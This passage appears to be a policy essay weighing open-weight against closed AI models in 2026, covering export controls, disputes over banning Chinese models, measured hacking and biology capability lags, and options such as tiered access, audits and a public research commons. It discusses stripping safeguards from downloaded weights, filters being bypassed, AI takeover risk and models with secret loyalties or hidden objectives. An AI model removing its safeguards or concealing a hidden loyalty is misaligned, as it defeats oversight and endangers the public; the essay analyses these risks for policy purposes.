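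**What ended the controls.** The existence of comparable models gave Anthropic an argument against the order. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit for one of the vulnerabilities. If so, the order had not kept this ability from anybody, since a foreign attacker could have used Kimi. Replication weakens a government's case for restricting one model when others can do the same things.

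But Anthropic had said much the same on the day of the order, and the controls stayed in place for more than two weeks. In the meantime it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also promised officials expanded early access to new frontier models, staff to help with their tests, a significant amount of computing power and advance copies of its reports on threats. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Negotiation was therefore probably the main reason the controls were lifted.

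The order shows how quickly a government could cut off a closed model, including for worse reasons than concern about cyberattacks. It does not prove that the government was abusing its power in this case, since officials may have been sincerely worried about such attacks.

Replication can also weaken a developer that is resisting a government. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Department of War full access to Claude, objecting to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in early June the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, rejected the company's petition to change this, and the dispute was heading to a federal court. If the department can get an equally good model elsewhere,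 or download one, Anthropic's refusal hinders it very little. Alternatives protect users from Anthropic, but they also make the company's limits on surveillance easier to avoid.

### The fight over copying after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems. American officials were soon debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which had just proved useful as an alternative.

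The Trump administration had considered restricting Chinese AI before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

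The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that senior officials, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

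Kratsios's accusation may be true, but distillation of Fable 5 can explain only part of K3's performance. Before K3 came out, Fable 5 had been publicly available for about eighteen days, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 to 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to improve K3 in the last stages of training, but it must have pre-trained the model earlier. It might also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had already alleged.

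### Did closed developers ask for a ban?

According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Axios quotes a source close to the administration as saying that leading AI developers or their allies came back every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Within days of K3's release, Sacks publicly made a similar charge, writing that the leading closed developers, already a duopoly by revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". This is an accusation of attempted regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the government bodies meant to regulate them.

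Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a company post on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent this, noting that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thought legitimate American businesses were unlikely to carry them out. He said such a ban would mostly shield American developers from competition, and that this had never been his aim.

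Amodei proposed three other measures. Each would make one of the routes to replication harder, at least for some developers.

| Proposal | Amodei's reason | Route it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling | China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips | Rebuilds by Chinese developers |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | It lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow | Distillation |
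| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Some models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and nobody can withdraw weights after release | Forks, if a model fails |

Amodei's denial and the Times report can both be true. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, whereas the Times wrote about restrictions on Chinese rivals, and two of his three proposals are such restrictions. The claim by Axios's source is harder to reconcile with the denial, but it comes from one anonymous person, and "leading AI labs or their allies" might not include Anthropic.

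The measures would also affect people outside China. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so if they had fewer chips and could not distil American models, customers everywhere would probably have weaker alternatives to closed services. Amodei thinks that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, so without it outsiders would presumably lag further behind.

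Under the same safety tests, an open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes if testers assume that anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards. Amodei thought testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make them safer. He also approved of exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. That would protect most small developers, but not the few open-weight models capable enough to compete with closed ones.

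None of this proves that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's business. He had made the same arguments about authoritarian governments and misuse in an essay six months earlier, before K3 existed. A company could support these measures for safety or for profit, as with Fable 5's hidden limits, and Anthropic would benefit either way.

### The industry letter

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter against restrictions on open models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. They argued that open weights create competition and keep customers from being locked into a single provider, which is much the same as the argument for replication. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can control a model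 after its release, but said that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models was also a risk because those models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

The signatories defended distillation too, calling it a widely used and legitimate technique. They wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial rules, and Amodei agreed. He disagreed with their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

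Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI, which was not an original signatory. Anthropic is not on the list.

OpenAI's signature is weak evidence about what it had wanted from the government, because signing required little of the company and much of the industry had already signed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a meeting on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. However, OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials over GPT-5.6, and it may have signed because it did not want the government to gain more say over which models companies can offer.

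The companies on the other side also had commercial interests. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and that open models could become more important to it as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on its hardware. Replit, which signed the letter, sells services built on other companies' models and benefits when those models get cheaper. Its president hoped that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

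Both sides lobbied, so the accusation of regulatory capture could apply to either. According to the Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House, and coordinated their response through private messages and calls. Brockman had given $26 million to a political group that supports Trump. Sacks may have been right about what closed developers wanted, but they had not gotten it and did not control the administration, which had switched off Anthropic's best model in June and later backed away, at least for a time, from restricting the company's Chinese rivals.

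### What the government did

After the industry's protest, the administration backed away from sanctions and bans for the time being and turned to making American open models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy may also have influenced the decision.

The White House's new framework for testing AI before release also left out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, developers can voluntarily submit closed models for review, and the text explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The framework did not settle how to treat Chinese models, though a voluntary system would have had little effect on Moonshot or Alibaba anyway.

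Some members of Congress still wanted restrictions. According to Smalley, the two House chairmen who had investigated American companies' use of Chinese models proposed in November to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. Under this plan, most private companies could keep using Chinese models, but a defence contractor or a power company would need a different fallback. American open models could serve as one, though in late 2026 the best of them were weaker than several Chinese ones.

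The government was much less tolerant of the other ways to copy a model. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI was meant to help American companies resist Chinese distillers. The government also kept its controls on chip exports, although smugglers were getting around them. In July, Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of helping to illegally export servers containing restricted chips.

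Protest won Chinese open-weight models at least a reprieve, but replication had made the protest powerful. Hundreds of companies had built products on open models, hosted them or sold hardware to people who ran them, so they stood to lose money from a ban. Some of the richest companies in the world signed the July letter, whereas the researchers who objected to Fable 5's hidden limits had only their own reputations and Anthropic's as leverage.

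Those companies defended the right to download a model because it suited their business, and may defend it less strongly if their interests change. They also did not secure a supply of new models. If distillation becomes harder and chips remain scarce in China, outsiders will depend even more on whether a few developers can afford to train strong models and still choose to publish them.

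## Whether the spread of capability costs more than the check is worth

When a developer publishes the weights of a strong model, criminals can download them as easily as honest customers can. If open models lag closed ones by only a short time, users can leave a closed developer more easily, but society has less time to prepare for misuse.

A simple inequality states the conflict exactly. Let *L* be the lag. Let *P* be the time defenders need to prepare once a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, for example to repair software or develop a vaccine. Let *T* be the time a developer's abuse would take to do most of its damage. An open-weight model arrives soon enough to help users if *L* is less than *T*, and late enough for defenders if *L* is at least *P*. Both are true only when

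*P* ≤ *L* < *T*.

Suppose defenders need six months to prepare for the spread of a capability, and a developer's abuse of it would take a year to do its damage. If outsiders take eight months to copy or rebuild the system, defenders have enough time and outsiders can still check the developer. If defenders need three years, no lag achieves both, because the damage would be done before they were ready.

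These numbers differ from one ability to another. Users who want to leave a closed developer mostly need ordinary abilities such as writing and programming, but the danger comes mostly from a few abilities, above all hacking and biology. An open-weight model could in principle be close to the frontier in the ordinary abilities and far behind in the dangerous ones, but in practice a model that is good at programming tends to be good at finding faults in programs. Zhipu wrote on the download page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. The growth was at least partly deliberate, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments.

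Keeping weights secret does not make *L* infinite either, because other states can build their own models and thieves can steal weights. A restriction on publishing therefore only delays the spread of capability.

### What a developer loses once the weights are public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can never monitor, patch or withdraw a copy of a model once someone has downloaded it. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into the model and share the altered copy.

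The publisher also no longer knows what people do with the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the publisher cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, so a lack of known attacks using an open-weight model is weak evidence that none have happened. They suggest watching for indirect signs, such as attempts to misuse similar closed services. When the publisher fixes a fault, the fix reaches only people who choose to install it.

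Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Their argument is more convincing for retraining than for running. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fit on eight H100 chips, which would cost $16 an hour at the rate used earlier.

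Closed developers' controls fail too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. But Anthropic could respond by training a new filter and applying it to every user at once.

### How far open models lag at hacking

AISI's first public analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones, in July 2026, used 70 short tasks such as finding software flaws and working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the eight hardest were at the level of someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

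AISI also ran each model ten times against a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The new estimate is for the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. The network was also easier to attack than a well-defended company, because it had no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

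Open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would partly make up for V4-Pro's weaker abilities if the target did not notice the failures.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer lag. On Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Zhipu published the weights at the end of August, so those closed models date from January or February.

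That seems to conflict with a simple reading of Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from start to finish without help. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities had arrived, including GLM-5.3. If Epoch's index is right, GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview overall. It may do the same kind of work less reliably. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

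There was a closer match by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had thought this level of ability too dangerous for general release, and in June it had released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. About five months later, in November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download.

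| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three harder networks | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

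### Whether a few months help defenders

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start. Its Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Developers still have to fix each vulnerability, and users have to install the fix. A browser that updates itself might be safe within weeks, but a hospital may keep an old scanner running for years. *P* is therefore shorter than the lag for some software and much longer for the rest.

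Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued prematurely in June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. A month later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests of Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese model, on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did this with none. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones, a multi-step test, in one of ten attempts, but on average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and its weights in November, were therefore of some value to defenders.

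Open models help defenders too. In the July letter against restrictions, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, the signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. The best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Zhipu also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

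In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) doubts that broad access favours defenders overall. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also cannot fully trust unreliable AI tools inside the systems they most need to protect. Zhang cites an early poll of experts who expected attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. Software defenders do have one advantage, because a single repair can protect every copy of a program.

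The head start also depends on the kind of power that critics of closed developers worry about. For several months Anthropic decided which organisations could use the strongest hacking model available. Those it left out had to hope that the chosen defenders would also find the flaws in their software.

### What the evidence on biology shows

Two studies from 2025 give the most direct evidence on whether published models could help someone make a biological weapon. One tested novices in a laboratory, and the other tested what a skilled attacker could get out of a model.

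*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

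Only four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI models also got further through nearly all the procedures, even when they did not finish. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

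So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit to novices is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. People with laboratory training might get more help from the models, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

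Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, examined what a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained a copy to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker would have good engineers and over a million dollars' worth of computing time.

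The altered copy did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on every biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the copy did not reach that threshold either. The copy was slightly better at biology than other open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

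### How far these results still apply

Both sets of results are more than a year old. The AI group had only older models until about the last two weeks of the trial, when it could use GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch's general index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the first half of 2026, scores 151.6. If general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, the trial probably understates how much Kimi K2.6 would help a novice. The trial is an even weaker guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it provides no evidence about what happens when a model directs automated laboratory equipment.

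The result for gpt-oss has held up less well. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology. Open-weight models have since passed the general level of OpenAI's best models from that summer, so some have probably reached the level at which OpenAI thought extra safeguards were necessary. The safeguards on these models seem weaker. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although this does not show that its answers would help anyone build a weapon.

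Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but that does not establish that it was equally good at biology.

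### Whether biology favours attackers

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that biology may heavily favour attackers. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, but developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

The argument that defenders need their own models is much weaker in biology than in computing. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to trace an intruder in hours, but a hospital with the same model could not vaccinate a city that quickly. However good the model was at designing vaccines, someone would still have to test, make and deliver them. *P* is several years for biology, so an open-weight model with this ability would arrive much too early if the lag stayed close to what it is now.

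Amodei's argument depends on whether models can help people overcome the practical difficulties, and the trial suggests that in 2025 they mostly could not. He wants the safety tests he proposed to apply worldwide, including in China, because a test required only of American developers would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model.

Other measures can reduce the danger without restricting whole models. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences and check who their customers are. Developers can keep dangerous biology out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained without such material did no worse on unrelated tasks, and it was very hard to add the knowledge later. But attackers can still give a model information that it did not learn in training, and partial filtering may do little. OpenAI roughly halved some of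 the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such reduction.

If thorough filtering works, it would largely remove the conflict for biology, because a customer who wants to escape an abusive developer rarely needs a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. It would help much less with hacking, because programmers need many of the same skills.

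### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against benefits

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), Greenblatt tried to compare the harms and benefits directly. He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He assumed that Covid killed 30 million people and that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so to reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than Covid.

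At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model as a closed service, would add that much to the economy, so on these figures alone publication would be a mistake.

He nevertheless thought the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because he was more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights might reduce the risk of takeover by letting researchers outside the companies study models in depth and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

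A short calculation shows why he reached this conclusion despite the large number of deaths. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. If a year of open weights reduced that danger by one part in 16,000, it would save as many lives in expectation as it took. For someone who thought the danger was a hundred times smaller, the reduction would have to be one part in 160, still under 1%.

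Since the required effect is so small, the answer depends heavily on whether open weights reduce the danger at all. They could increase it, because they also help outsiders make AI more capable, and a closer race leaves developers less time for safety work. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely than a closed release, but that does not show that publishing them makes it less likely.

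One commenter objected that safety researchers had mostly worked with small models and barely used DeepSeek's largest ones, so publishing only small models might provide most of the benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. Another commenter suggested that a surge in bioterrorism might make society worse at decisions when good ones mattered most. A third found it suspicious that AI companies and employees with large shareholdings so often conclude that open models are dangerous. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

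The trial by Hong and colleagues, published after Greenblatt's essay, suggests that mid-2025 models did not yet give novices the kind of help he had in mind. But his estimate is about models that do give such help, whenever they are developed.

Greenblatt also gives little weight in his calculation to replication as a check on developers. He mentions that public awareness could make an AI-assisted coup less likely, but does not count the value of users being able to leave or of other groups having comparable models. Including these would strengthen the case for publication. But he also says that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

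He would not campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood", but he thought that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them. He expected publication to become harmful once models could make AI methods advance about 1.5 times as fast, spread and maintain themselves without human help, or significantly speed up research on biological weapons.

Closed models may have passed the first of these points. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as before, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR measured something slightly different from Greenblatt's threshold, and an outsider with fewer chips would gain less from the same model. Still, open-weight models are only a few months behind, so Greenblatt's argument for tolerating their release may soon no longer apply.

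### Delayed and tested release

Outsiders can get some protection without general publication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject a simple choice between open and closed models. Tse and colleagues likewise list several stages in between, such as access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users.

Developers have tried delaying releases, but only briefly. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

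Two weeks added very little to a lag of several months. They also did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues later found that simple techniques got around those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. None of the same attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

A longer delay would protect defenders better but leave users less protected. If open models were a year behind, the leaders' models could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as open models could, at the growth rate Mozilla's figures imply. Users could still fall back on the last model published if a developer cut them off or overcharged them for years, but they would have almost no protection against a developer that used a much stronger secret model to seize power.

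Developers can publish a model when it passes a test, rather than after a fixed delay, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's High threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The weakness of the second question is that a series of releases could each pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, and together add up to a large increase in risk, as Tse and colleagues warn. They would also consider how well society can cope, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once more laboratories screen DNA orders.

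Whoever runs the tests could abuse them. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to pass it, and a government could keep failing the models of companies it dislikes. Because no test can prove a model safe, a biased official would always have a plausible reason to ask for more evidence. Closed developers might also lobby for a threshold that their open rivals can't meet. Publishing the methods and letting a second institution repeat the tests would make such abuse harder.

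### Sharing access among several institutions

Another option is to give the strongest models to several institutions, such as universities, security agencies and allied governments, but not to everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers. The public could download models for education, registered users could get more capable ones for research and business, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. An independent body would set the tiers.

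This would limit misuse, but it would not check developers much if they still hosted the models in the top tier. Project Glasswing's members, for example, could use Mythos Preview only on Anthropic's terms, and when the government's order arrived in June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for its vetted partners along with everyone else.

The check is stronger if each institution holds a copy of the weights and has the hardware to run it. The institutions could keep essential services going if the developer cut off access. They could also compare the developer's answers with their own copy's, which would expose hidden degradation and some kinds of censorship. If the developer had to hand over its internal models too, no small group would have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Such access is the most direct route to a coup that Forethought describes. But the institutions would need far more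 computing power to resist a coup than to check a few suspicious answers, and their copies would contain any secret loyalty that the original had.

More copies also create more opportunities for theft. If ten institutions each had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%. A thief could then publish the model, which would spread the danger the arrangement was supposed to contain.

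A developer could capture the arrangement by choosing only friendly institutions, and a government could do so if all the institutions were in its territory. The institutions might also come to like their privileges and oppose wider access. Spreading the copies across countries and having someone other than the developer choose the institutions would help, though no government is likely to want a rival to hold its best military technology. Glasswing and Zhipu's programme for security partners show that developers will let others use a model, but both left the developer in charge.

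### Buying from several providers

A government can buy AI from several developers without publishing anything. It can then keep working if one developer raises its price, refuses to serve it or fails, and it can use one developer's system to check another's work for signs of a secret loyalty. This protects the government and the public services that depend on it. Ordinary users gain only if the contracts keep more developers in business.

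The spread of capability does nothing to restrain a government that wants to abuse its own power, and it makes it easier for that government to get around one provider's limits, such as Anthropic's on mass surveillance. A ruling faction could also award contracts only to loyal companies. If contracts applied the same legal limits to every provider, and a court or legislature could enforce those limits, a government could not get around them by buying from whichever company objects least.

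Governments already use versions of this check. The offline Chinese project called for models from four developers, and any one of them would have difficulty cutting it off. But it offers no protection to people the Chinese state might use the models against.

### Independent auditing

Audits are best suited to abuses that users cannot see, such as secret loyalties, hidden degradation and slanted answers. They could also cover models that a developer has never released, which competition for customers cannot constrain. Auditors can work inside the company, so audits do not require the weights to spread.

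The experiments on hidden objectives suggest that auditors need both the weights and the training data. They would also have to repeat the audit regularly, because a developer can change a model afterward, and confirm that the model the developer serves is the one they examined.

Governments and developers have tried parts of this. In joint tests in July, AISI and CAISI examined closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. They measured the models' hacking ability but did not look for secret loyalties. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from the published report. Auditors also have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that invites them in.

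A government institute has more authority, but a government could tell its auditors to ignore an AI system's loyalty to that government. Several auditors under different governments, with a legal right of access and the freedom to publish their conclusions, would be harder to control. Auditors still cannot stop an abuse unless courts, employees or customers act on their reports, and customers can do that much more easily if they have another model to use.

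### A publicly funded research commons

Konwinski's proposed research commons would supply such a model, or at least the people who could build one. It would use public money, philanthropy and company contributions to give researchers at many institutions frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Konwinski hopes that a smaller budget would push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the frontier companies overlook. He says the aim is not to recreate those companies, and he does not want unconditional openness. In July 2026, participants at the Open Frontier meeting resolved to create such a commons.

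A commons that trained a competitive model could protect the public from being overcharged, censored or cut off, and would not have to make a profit. It could also train independent auditors. It would help much less against a developer with a large hidden lead. Staying a year behind would cost it far less than keeping up, as it would a commercial follower.

Its funders could capture it. A government that provides most of the money might demand a say in what the model will discuss, and a company that donates chips might steer research away from its own products. Long-term funding from several countries would reduce both risks. The Swiss consortium, Ai2 and Marin have shown that public or non-profit groups can train useful models in the open, but none has done so at the frontier.

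If a commons reached the frontier, its managers would have to decide whether to publish the weights. Publishing them would give everyone a fallback, but it would also spread any dangerous abilities, just as a company's release does. If the managers kept the weights private, they would be deciding who may use a frontier model. They could reasonably publish models trained on well-filtered biology data soon after training and wait longer with models that are unusually good at hacking. Users would then need some way to challenge those decisions.
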